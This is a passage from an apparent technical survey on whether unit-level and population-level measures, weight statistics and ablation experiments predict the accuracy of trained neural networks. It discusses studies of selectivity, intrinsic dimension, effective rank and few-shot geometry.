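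The form of the predictor also matters. Decision trees, which can combine the statistics in complicated ways, gave the best results. For the photograph networks, the trees reached 0.98, while a nearly linear predictor using the same 56 statistics reached 0.73. Tsai and Cox had 100 networks, too few to reliably fit a predictor as flexible as the trees.

Even so, the weights contain information beyond the training settings. For the networks trained on photographs, the seven training settings left 6.6% of the variance unexplained, while the weight statistics left 1.6%.

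Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, examined large published networks without training a predictor on thousands of examples. For each layer's table of weights W, they computed the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which show how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns of input. In well-trained networks, the number of eigenvalues of a given size falls off roughly as λ^(−α). Their theory implies that networks with smaller exponents are better. One of their measures averages the exponent over the L layers, giving more weight to layers with large eigenvalues:

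α̂ = (1/L) Σ αₗ log λₘₐₓ,ₗ.

They compared this number with published error rates in four series of image classifiers, each built on one basic design. R² was 0.92 for six VGG networks, 0.96 for five ResNets, 0.89 for a larger set of 19 ResNets and 0.98 for four DenseNets. Simpler measures of weight size did about as well in some series but often could not distinguish well-trained networks from poorly trained ones.

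These samples are small, and members of a series differ mainly in depth, so any property that changes with depth would correlate with accuracy, as with Tsai and Cox's one-level and two-level networks. The set of 19 ResNets is the most informative of the four, and it has the lowest R².

### How the task gets into the weights

Weights alone cannot determine accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the task. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits almost perfectly, and someone redefines the correct answers so that every 3 counts as a 4, every 4 as a 5, and so on. The network's accuracy falls almost to zero, but its weights have not changed. Predicting accuracy from weights alone therefore requires assuming that each network is tested on the task it was trained for.

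Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor depends implicitly on the training images. It learns from networks of known accuracy, and it uses weights that have already adapted to the images and their labels. Martin and colleagues' measures don't require learning from other networks, but they also use adapted weights, since every network in a series had learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

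The task also influences what single units detect, so measuring a trained unit without task images does not make the measurement independent of the task. Zhou and colleagues examined a network trained to colour grey photographs and found that almost none of its units detected colours, which its input never contained. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, and one unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

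The weight predictors also work to some extent on other tasks. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor for one image collection to networks trained on another, Kendall's coefficient was between 0.60 and 0.80, so it ordered 80% to 90% of pairs of networks correctly. For 216 much larger networks trained on colour photographs, the coefficient was between 0.28 and 0.59, or 64% to 80% of pairs. Some signs of successful training therefore seem to be shared across several tasks and architectures. But every network was still scored on its own training task, so the result doesn't show that weights can predict a network's performance on a task it never learned. For the larger networks, the predictions also followed training accuracy slightly better than accuracy on new images.

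The weight results show that a network's accuracy can be explained without showing it the task's images. They don't contradict Tsai and Cox's narrower finding, because the weight statistics describe whole layers and don't use optimal stimuli. But the intrinsic measures may have done poorly in 2015 partly because random filters contain no information about the task.

Unterthiner and colleagues have published their 120,000 networks, so one could test this directly by computing the four intrinsic properties for a sample of them and checking whether these predict accuracy better than the training settings do. The sample should include only networks that learned their task, because otherwise a high R² might again mean little more than that the measures can distinguish failed training from successful training.

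## Trained networks measured on task images, and rankings across tasks

No known study has repeated Tsai and Cox's comparison on trained networks, so the evidence on whether extrinsic measures keep their advantage there is indirect. It comes from a face-recognition study that compares single units with the population on the same images, and from studies that test population measures across many trained networks.

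### Units and populations in a face network

Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, examined a 101-layer network trained to recognise faces on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They showed it 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people from another collection and recorded the responses of the 512 units in its top layer. The main task was face matching, as in Tsai and Cox's study. They also tested whether the responses reveal gender and head angle, neither of which the network had learned to report.

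For each unit, they calculated how much of the variance in its responses comes from differences between people, between men and women, and between head angles. They then tested the units together, using either all of them or random samples of as few as two. To match faces, they directly compared the units' responses to two photographs and scored the results by AUC, the probability that two photographs of one person get a higher similarity score than photographs of two different people. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For gender and head angle, they trained linear readouts and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

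| | Average share of a unit's variance | All 512 units | Random samples of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | AUC about 1.0 | AUC 0.95 with 16 units, 0.80 with 4, 0.72 with 2 |
| Gender | 0.45% | 91.1% correct | Steady decline |
| Head angle | 0.20% | Within 7.35 degrees | No better than chance with 32 units |

The unit-level figures are not misleading for identity, because it accounts for at least 65% of the variance in every unit and the units are nearly uncorrelated, so each one adds new information. The 69.1% is somewhat inflated, because sorting random numbers into 3,531 groups of about six would "explain" 16% of their variance. Correcting for this gives about 63%.

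The unit-level figures for gender and head angle are misleading. Single units alone would probably suggest that the network had discarded both, yet readouts of the whole layer recover them by combining many weak units. If the units were completely uncorrelated, about 220 of them with a share of 0.45% each would be enough to determine gender perfectly. The real units are correlated, so a readout of 512 gets gender right 91.1% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "male".

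A principal component analysis of the whole layer shows why this information is hard to see in single units. The 150 or so components with the most variance mainly carried identity, components 150 to 200 mainly carried gender, and later components mainly carried head angle. Each unit combined all three kinds of component in similar proportions, so identity obscured gender and head angle. A readout can still recover head angle by giving large weights to directions in which the responses vary little.

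The average information in a unit can rise while the information in the population falls. Each layer computes its responses from those of the layer before, so the whole layer cannot contain more information about the image, but it can gather into one unit information that was spread over many. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured the information in single units of VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, using 1,500 photographs and 250 units per layer. In the trained network, the average unit's information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer and later fell below its level in an untrained version. Information about the orientation of edges peaked in the fifth layer. Unit averages on natural photographs can therefore show the effects of training clearly, but these averages compare layers, not networks of different accuracy.

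Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, are more positive about single units. In another face network, they found a subset of units that were selective for particular people and also helped to distinguish unfamiliar faces. The two studies are compatible because they use different criteria. Wang, Cao and colleagues classify a unit as identity-selective if it strongly prefers a few people, whereas Parde and colleagues' measure also counts moderate and low responses, which can separate people just as well.

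Parde and colleagues repeated their analysis on a network with a different architecture and got the same results. Two networks are too few to show which kind of measure better explains differences in accuracy between networks. Across a collection of face networks, the unit-level share for identity might predict face matching well, but it would probably predict poorly how well those networks reveal head angle.

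### Intrinsic dimension

Despite its name, intrinsic dimension is an extrinsic measure in Tsai and Cox's sense when it describes responses to task images. It is the number of coordinates needed to locate a response, where a coordinate can follow a curve. Points along a coiled wire therefore have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the coil extends in three directions.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from distances between neighbouring points. For each image i, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest one. If the points have roughly constant density at this scale, the ratio μᵢ follows the distribution d μ^−(d+1), where d is the dimension. The most likely value of d for N images is then

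d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.06 in 12 and 1.03 in 25, so the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first when d is large.

They applied this to the last hidden layer of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using about 2,000 training images. The dimension ranged from about 12 in the 152-layer ResNet to about 25 in AlexNet, although these layers have 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on new images. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94 (an R² of 0.88) across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. The relationship did not appear in untrained networks, so this measure might not have worked on Tsai and Cox's collection.

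If the 14 networks were independent, a correlation of 0.94 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.98. But the networks came from only three families, and the ResNets differ mainly in depth, so they are not fully independent.

Later results disagree even on the sign:

- *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also finds that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension generalise better.
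- *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds the same tendency in the last layer of Llama language models, but calls the measure a "weak proxy" for generalisation.
- Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, finds the opposite for a measure called effective dimension. Across 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, a higher effective dimension at the output went with higher accuracy.

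The conflict may arise because the studies measure different things. Ansuini and colleagues found that capturing 90% of the variance in the last hidden layer of VGG-16 took about 200 principal components, while their estimate of dimension from neighbours was about 18. The responses lie on a strongly curved surface, which can spread in many directions and still need few coordinates. Counting principal components did not reproduce their result. A network could therefore have a low dimension by one definition and a high one by another.

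The best dimension also depends on the task. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that the outputs of a classifier with C classes have an intrinsic dimension between log₂ C and C, and that good classifiers are at the lower limit. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that limit is about 10. In a regression task, where a network predicts several continuous numbers, the outputs of good networks have about the same dimension as the correct answers, and this dimension can be close to the maximum.

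*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for using the final layer. It derives an upper limit on the error from the dimension of a layer's responses and how strongly later layers can amplify small changes. No layers follow the final one, so the formula there has no term for the architecture. Two networks with the same upper limit can still differ in accuracy.

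The estimate also depends on scale. As *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out, multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor makes the measured dimension fall to 1, though a linear readout without a penalty on its weights could undo the stretching.

### Geometry and learning from few examples

A second group of population measures treats the responses to all images of one category as a cloud of points, often called a manifold. *Neural population geometry* (2021) describes manifold capacity as the largest number of categories per neuron that remain linearly separable. Theory links capacity to the radius and dimension of the manifolds.

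Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for a simpler readout that learns from only a few labelled images. It averages the responses to m examples of category a and does the same for category b, then assigns a new image to the nearer average. Its error rate on images from category a is approximately the area under a standard bell curve beyond the value

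SNR = ½ (S + B/m) / √(1/(Dm) + O_b/m + O_a).

The terms are as follows:

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by the squared radius of cloud a.
- B, the bias, is positive if cloud b is larger than cloud a and negative if it is smaller.
- D, the dimension, is the number of directions in which cloud a varies substantially.
- O_a and O_b, the overlaps, measure how far each cloud stretches along the line between the two centres.

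An SNR of 0 gives an error rate of 50%, an SNR of 1 gives 16%, and an SNR of 2 gives 2.3%. If the clouds are equally large and have no overlap, S is 0.25, and the readout learns from five examples, the error rate would be about 5% with a dimension of 35, which Sorscher and colleagues estimate for a trained network. It would be about 17% with a dimension of 12, their estimate for a high-level visual area in macaques.

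High dimension helps when learning from a few examples because the distances from a new image to the examples vary less. This advantage shrinks as the number of examples m grows, since the dimension D appears only in the term 1/(Dm). Low dimension is better for capacity, so a cloud that is well suited to learning from five examples can be bad for separating many familiar categories.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 categories that a ResNet50 had not seen in training. The errors it predicted for pairs of categories closely matched the measured ones. The readout was right 98.6% of the time after five examples per category and 92.0% after one. With five examples, accuracy was 56% from an untrained ResNet50 and 66% from the raw pixels, so random filters can make a task harder.

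*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) extends the formula from categories of objects to abstract rules. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) used the formula in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* to study why some brain areas and network layers classify better than others. The differences came from the distance between the centres of the clouds in the human visual cortex, and from dimension across most layers of artificial networks. The formula can therefore explain differences in accuracy that a single measure would miss.

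### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how evenly the population's responses spread over different directions. Let σₖ be the singular values of the table of responses, and let pₖ be σₖ divided by their sum. The effective rank is then

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Two equal singular values give 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38. The measure needs images but no labels. Researchers often call it RankMe when they apply it to networks trained without labels.

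Recent tests give mixed results. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) examines networks that learn to match images with captions, combining five image networks with six text networks. Larger text networks raised both the effective rank of the image responses and the performance of linear readouts. The size of the image network had much less effect on the rank. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares four networks on detecting disease in brain scans and finds that their order by effective rank does not match their order by performance.

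*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) reports training runs in which effective rank rose while a readout became worse at recovering known information from the responses. Part of the rise came from the average response, which RankMe does not subtract. The average's share of the total fell during training, which made the spread more even. But the rank also rose in most runs after subtracting the average.

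In the face network, for example, head angle lay in components with very little variance. Effective rank weights directions by how much the responses vary along them, so a network could lose those components with almost no change in its effective rank. A readout for head angle would then fail.

### Controlling for architecture and training

Partial correlation estimates how much of the link between a measure and accuracy remains after removing the linear effect of a possible common cause, such as depth. If x is the measure, y is accuracy and z is depth, it is

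(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose the measure and accuracy correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with depth at 0.9. The partial correlation, controlling for depth, is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. The measure seems to explain 64% of the variance in accuracy, but it would explain almost none of it among networks of equal depth.

Yadav controlled for model capacity and still found a partial correlation of 0.75 between effective dimension and accuracy. If the 52 networks were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.60 to 0.85. But networks in the same family share much of their design, and counting each of the 13 families as one observation widens the range to about 0.31 to 0.93. Published networks also differ in more than capacity. Newer ones often have better training procedures, which may raise both accuracy and effective dimension.

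Yadav also changed the networks directly. Adding noise to the responses lowered accuracy as it degraded the geometry, with a correlation of −0.94. Projecting the responses onto the principal components that hold 95% of the variance left accuracy almost unchanged, with an average loss of 0.03 percentage points. The two results don't establish causation in both directions, though Yadav takes them as evidence of it. Noise also destroys information, which could explain the loss of accuracy. The projection changed the geometry without improving accuracy, which if anything suggests that the two can vary separately.

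A stricter method compares networks that differ in only one setting, such as depth or learning rate, and calculates Kendall's coefficient within each group. The separate results are more informative than their average. A measure's average is 0 if it ranks networks perfectly when only depth changes and in reverse order when only the learning rate changes. Its overall correlation with accuracy could still be high in a collection with many depths and few learning rates.

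This method requires training networks for the purpose. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trains 108 small language models, varying their size, the amount of training text, the batch size, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. It concludes that the effective rank of the final weight matrix helps to predict performance but does not determine it. This rank is computed from the weights, so the paper doesn't test a measure based on task data.

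A measure should also predict performance better than information that is already available. In Unterthiner and colleagues' collections, seven training settings alone explained at least 92% of the variance in accuracy. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) points out that an earlier study of effective rank in speech networks did not report how well the ordinary training loss predicts performance. The earlier study therefore doesn't show whether calculating the rank was worth the effort.

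### Measures that nearly restate accuracy

Some extrinsic measures predict accuracy because they nearly measure it. In the extreme case, we could use a network's accuracy on half of the labelled test images to predict its accuracy on the other half. The prediction would be excellent, but it wouldn't explain why some networks do better.

This is partly true of the formula for few-shot learning. Sorscher and colleagues derived it to give the readout's error, and its terms come from labelled images of the same categories that the readout must distinguish. It can estimate in advance how well a network will transfer to a new task, but one could use the same labelled images to calculate the averages and count the errors directly. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the geometry of whole classes as the analysis most tightly coupled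 to classification accuracy. Some of the measures in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) are even closer to accuracy because they include only the task-relevant part of the spread within each cloud.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues define summary statistics of learning as a set of quantities that together are sufficient to predict performance. Because the definition requires them to predict performance, the fact that they do so is not a discovery about them.

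These measures can still explain something by dividing accuracy into parts. St-Yves and colleagues did this and traced differences to distance in the brain and to dimension in artificial networks, which a single accuracy score would not have revealed. But a high R² for such a measure is not evidence that task images are a better basis for explanation than optimal stimuli.

| Measure | Uses task images | Uses their labels |
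|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity of optimal stimuli | No | No |
| Encoding specificity | Yes | No |
| Intrinsic dimension | Yes | No |
| Effective rank | Yes | No |
| Share of a unit's variance due to identity | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold capacity for classes | Yes | Yes |
| Few-shot SNR | Yes | Yes |

The objection is much weaker for Tsai and Cox's extrinsic measures, which used face patches without the identity labels. The seven measures explained 71% of the variance in the networks' published accuracies, although the regression used those accuracies to weight the measures. A rough calculation suggests that testing each network on another 1,000 labelled pairs would explain about 70%. The 100 networks' accuracies covered a range of about 12 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2.4, and the sampling error of such a test would be about 1.4 points. The test might explain more,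 because networks tend to fail on the same pairs.

Intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer is a borderline case. Computing it requires no labels, but that layer is one step from the output, and training with labels has pulled images of the same class together. A low dimension there may largely reflect successful classification. Measures from earlier layers would be more informative about how a network achieves its accuracy.

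### Do networks keep their ranking on other tasks?

Tsai and Cox suspect that networks rank differently on different tasks. If so, no fixed property of a network can predict its accuracy on every task.

The ranking of networks changes little between closely related tasks. Sorscher and colleagues compared about a dozen networks' accuracy on the ImageNet categories they were trained on with their accuracy on new categories learned from a few examples. The correlation was 0.92, with a 95% range of about 0.75 to 0.98. Yadav reports that the relationship between effective dimension and accuracy also holds when ImageNet networks classify CIFAR-10, another collection of photographs. Both studies tested object recognition in photographs, so they don't show whether the same holds for medical scans or for estimating the angle of a face.

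Differences between networks can also matter for one task and hardly at all for another. In the face network, 32 random units were enough for nearly perfect face matching but were no better than chance for head angle. The full layer was at least as good on both tasks, so the order did not reverse, but the difference was almost zero for face matching and very large for head angle.

The ranking of networks can also depend on how their responses are read out. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* reports that larger text networks improved linear readouts of the image responses, but could reduce accuracy when images were classified without a trained readout, by comparing them with written class names. A measure of the image responses that predicts one score well may therefore predict the other poorly.

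A change in ranking between two tasks limits how well a fixed measure can predict accuracy on both. If the accuracies have a correlation of r across networks, the best single measure for both tasks is the sum of the two standardized accuracies, which explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance in each. This is 96% when r = 0.92, so one fixed property could predict both tasks almost perfectly, but only 50% when the tasks are uncorrelated. For K tasks that all correlate at r with one another, the limit is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, which approaches r as the number of tasks grows.

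Tsai and Cox's four intrinsic measures are less restricted than a single score because a regression can weight them differently for each task. But four fixed numbers can explain, on average, at most 4/K of the variance on K unrelated tasks, or 20% for 20 tasks. Extrinsic measures don't have this limit because investigators recompute them from each task's images.

However, the limit cannot explain the low score of 34% on faces in the 2015 comparison, because that regression covered only one task and its weights were fitted to that task. Changes in ranking would make it harder to use the same intrinsic measures for other tasks.

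## Experiments that remove or suppress selective units

Correlations alone cannot show whether a unit property matters for accuracy, so researchers have to change the property and measure the effect. They have mainly done this by removing selective units from trained networks, or by adding a term to the training objective that makes units less selective. Most of these experiments concern class selectivity.

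### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues calculate the index as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's average response to its preferred class and μ_rest its average response to all the others. For a feature map, they first average the responses over all positions in the image. The table shows four hypothetical units in a task with four classes.

| Unit | Average responses | μ_max | μ_rest | Index |
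|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.20 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Unit C separates the fourth class from the others as sharply as unit A separates the first, yet its index is only 0.20. The number of classes also affects the index. In a task with 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to 100 of them and not at all to the rest has an index of 0.82, although its response gives little information about which of the 100 is present.

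The class selectivity index is computed for each unit from the task's images and their labels. Experiments on it can therefore test whether a unit-level property matters for performance, but not whether optimal stimuli are informative. Morcos and colleagues conclude that searching for a unit's optimal input "may be misleading", but this is a conjecture because they did not measure any optimal inputs. Their results are still relevant to the 2015 comparison. If the index fails to explain performance, unsuitable stimuli cannot be the reason, because the index is computed from the test images themselves.

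### Removing one unit at a time

Ablating a unit means fixing its output at a constant, usually zero, and testing the network again without retraining it. Morcos and colleagues did this in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They compared each unit's selectivity with how much its removal increased the test loss, a measure of error on new images.

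In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so selectivity accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the ranks. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes, and found similar results.

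*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) also reports that deleting a selective unit tended to improve performance slightly, while deleting a non-selective one tended to reduce it. However, networks with both kinds of unit performed better than networks with only one kind, so the selective units were of some use.

The results also depend on which constant replaces a unit's output. Morcos and colleagues found that using the unit's average output harmed performance more than using zero, even though the average should be less disruptive because it gives later layers a typical value. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that zero did more harm in a few of their networks.

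Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, note that linear classifiers trained on a network's responses identify highly selective units as the most important. Ablation tests whether the network itself relies on those units, rather than whether an outside observer could use them.

### Damage to single classes

Measuring overall accuracy is biased against selective units. If a unit responds to only one class, setting it to zero changes nothing for images of other classes, so the network can lose at most its accuracy on that class. On a task with 1,000 equally common classes, this lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, whereas removing a unit that responds to every class can lower it by more.

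Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affects accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks, an AlexNet, recognises 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points for bedrooms and 23 points for youth hostels. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

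The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will tend to look large even if the removed unit has no special role. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions instead of units. They rotated the layer's responses at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. The largest loss for any class was generally smaller than when they removed a unit. Units in trained networks therefore have a more specialised role than arbitrary mixtures of units, although the difference in overall accuracy between the two kinds of removal was tiny.

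Removing more selective units also tended to cause a larger maximum loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call this correlation particularly strong, but Barrett and colleagues put it at about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. It is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change, and it accounts for about 5% of the variance. Barrett and colleagues point out that some highly selective units were critical for a class, while many others were unimportant.

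Selectivity was more useful for predicting which class would suffer when a unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the scene network from different starting weights. Using the units of three copies, they fitted a classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would damage most, given the unit's selectivity for each class. The classifier was right for 38% of the units in the other two copies, far more than expected from guessing among 365 classes. A unit's selectivity is therefore related to its function, even though it hardly predicts the unit's effect on overall accuracy.

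A simpler property, the sum of a unit's absolute weights, predicted overall damage better. Disabling units with larger sums tended to cause greater losses, both overall and in the worst-affected class. Calculating the sum requires no images, yet it outperformed a unit-level measure made from task images, at least for predicting the overall importance of units within a trained network.

How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. Adding batch normalisation to the scene network reduced the class-specific damage from removing single units and left accuracy about the same. Zhou and colleagues also applied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to the last convolutional layer. This reduced the damage much further but lowered accuracy by 2%. A network can therefore spread information about a class over more units without becoming much less accurate.

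### Redundancy and the removal of many units

Removing one unit may do no harm because other units carry the same information. Suppose two units both respond with 1 to class A and 0 to class B, and the readout chooses class A when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit leaves the sum at 1 for class A and 0 for class B, so every decision remains correct, and testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both makes the sum always 0, so the readout always chooses class B and accuracy falls to 50%.

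According to Amjad and colleagues, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing two units together from a small digit network often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The study also removed 10% or 25% of the filters in individual layers of VGG-19, a larger network for photographs. The damage differed between classes, and accuracy on some classes improved.

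Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% after five units and over 40% after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. A class can therefore depend heavily on a small group of units, but these may not be the most selective ones, because Zhou and colleagues chose them by their effect on accuracy.

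Amjad and colleagues chose units by their properties instead. They trained fully connected networks on digits, clothing and everyday photographs, with 35 to 50 networks for each setting, and reduced each unit's output to "on" or "off". They then ranked the units, removed more and more of them from the top or bottom of the ranking, and measured the test error. One ranking used mutual information with the class. Another used a version of class selectivity:

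max over classes y of D(P(T | y) ‖ P(T)).

T is the unit's on-or-off output. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of T for images of class y differs from its distribution over all images.

The two measures can rank units differently. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly one class has a selectivity of 3.32 bits but only 0.47 bits of mutual information. A unit that is on for exactly five classes has 1 bit of each, so it is less selective but, on average, gives more information about an image's class.

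When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together, neither measure predicted importance well, consistent with the results of Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked the units within each layer separately, both measures were positively related to importance, at least in networks with ReLU. They attribute the difference to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

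Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause losses of 5 and 6 points when removed. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7 and cause losses of 1 and 2 points. In each layer, the more selective unit is more important. Across all four units, however, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is −0.6, because the later units are more selective but less important.

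This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and found no positive relationship in the later layers of their convolutional networks. The difference might come from the type of network, or from redundancy, since they removed single units.

An experiment on a larger network suggests that redundancy is only part of the explanation. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed units cumulatively from the four main modules of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order in the first three modules, but more damage in the last. Selective units therefore seem most useful near the output, where the network has to separate the classes, and less useful than average in earlier layers.

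Removing units in random order also gives a measure for comparing whole networks. Morcos and colleagues plotted accuracy on the training images against the number of units removed. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with various settings, the area under this curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

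That corresponds to about 84% of the variance in the ranks, and calculating the measure requires only training images. But the measure describes how well a network tolerates the loss of many units, not the tuning of individual units. The 192 networks also covered 96 combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size, which may affect both robustness and accuracy.

### Training networks to be less selective

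Even cumulative ablation can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place. It removes them from a network whose other weights have adapted to their presence. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI.

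The first part is the usual classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. In the second part, μ_SI is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. Leavitt and Morcos left the output layer out of this average because it has to be class-selective. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. With α = −1, for example, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

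They trained 20 networks for each value of α. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with α = 0 |
| Below −3.5 | Below 0.10 | Increasingly worse |
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points as selectivity fell to 0.22, then declined as selectivity fell further. Networks with average selectivities of 0.35 and 0.12 were equally accurate. A linear regression like the one Tsai and Cox used would miss much of this relationship because it can only fit a steady rise or fall.

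In the other networks, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. A version of VGG16 lost 0.5% accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 5, and about 1% when it fell by a factor of 10.

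Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy, and in ResNet18 even the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried caused a significant loss. Neither nearly silent units nor dead units explained this loss. A unit that is silent for almost all images and responds weakly to a few can have a very high selectivity index, so training could have increased selectivity by silencing units. But most units still responded to at least 80% of the images when accuracy had already dropped.

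These experiments compare whole networks, so they address Tsai and Cox's question more directly than ablating units within one network does. They show that high selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. The reason accuracy improved in ResNet18 is less clear. The penalty may have improved accuracy on new images by preventing the network from fitting its training images too closely, as many penalties do, in which case the lower selectivity could be a side effect rather than the cause of the improvement.

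### Whether selectivity moved to mixtures of units

A network could satisfy the penalty and remain selective if its selectivity were spread over mixtures of units, which a linear readout can use as well as single units. Leavitt and Morcos looked for this in two ways.

They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks by finding the mixtures of units in each that correlate most strongly. Reversibly mixing a network's units, or adding constants to their responses, does not change the result. If the penalty had done only this, networks trained with and without it should have differed no more than two networks trained with it. They differed more with every penalty in ResNet20 and all but the weakest in ResNet18, so the penalty had done more than mix the units or add constants to their responses.

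This result could reflect some other change in the networks rather than a loss of selectivity, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the mixtures of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum, averaged over the layers, fell as the penalty grew stronger, which is better evidence that the networks had become less selective overall.

The exception is the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty may have less effect there because these layers are close to the output. If single units in these layers did become less selective, mixtures of them must have preserved the selectivity, which would make sense because the output layer still has to separate the classes. The experiments therefore show that networks can work with much less selectivity in most layers, but not that they can work without it just before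 the output.

### Selective units early in training

To find out why networks learn selective units if they hardly need them, Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity during training. In the first three modules of ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell over the next few, but in the last module it stayed high.

Removing selective units from the first and third modules did more damage during this early peak than in later epochs, and the second module showed the same pattern less clearly. Even during the peak, removing random units from these modules did more damage than removing selective ones, so the selective units were still not more important than the average unit.

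Stronger evidence comes from penalising selectivity in the first three modules at different times. With α = −20, a penalty applied from the start lowered accuracy throughout training. Starting the same penalty after the first epoch or from the fifth epoch had almost no effect, so the critical period seems to be the first epoch. When Ranadive and colleagues switched off the penalty after the first few epochs, the network recovered over more than 20 further epochs.

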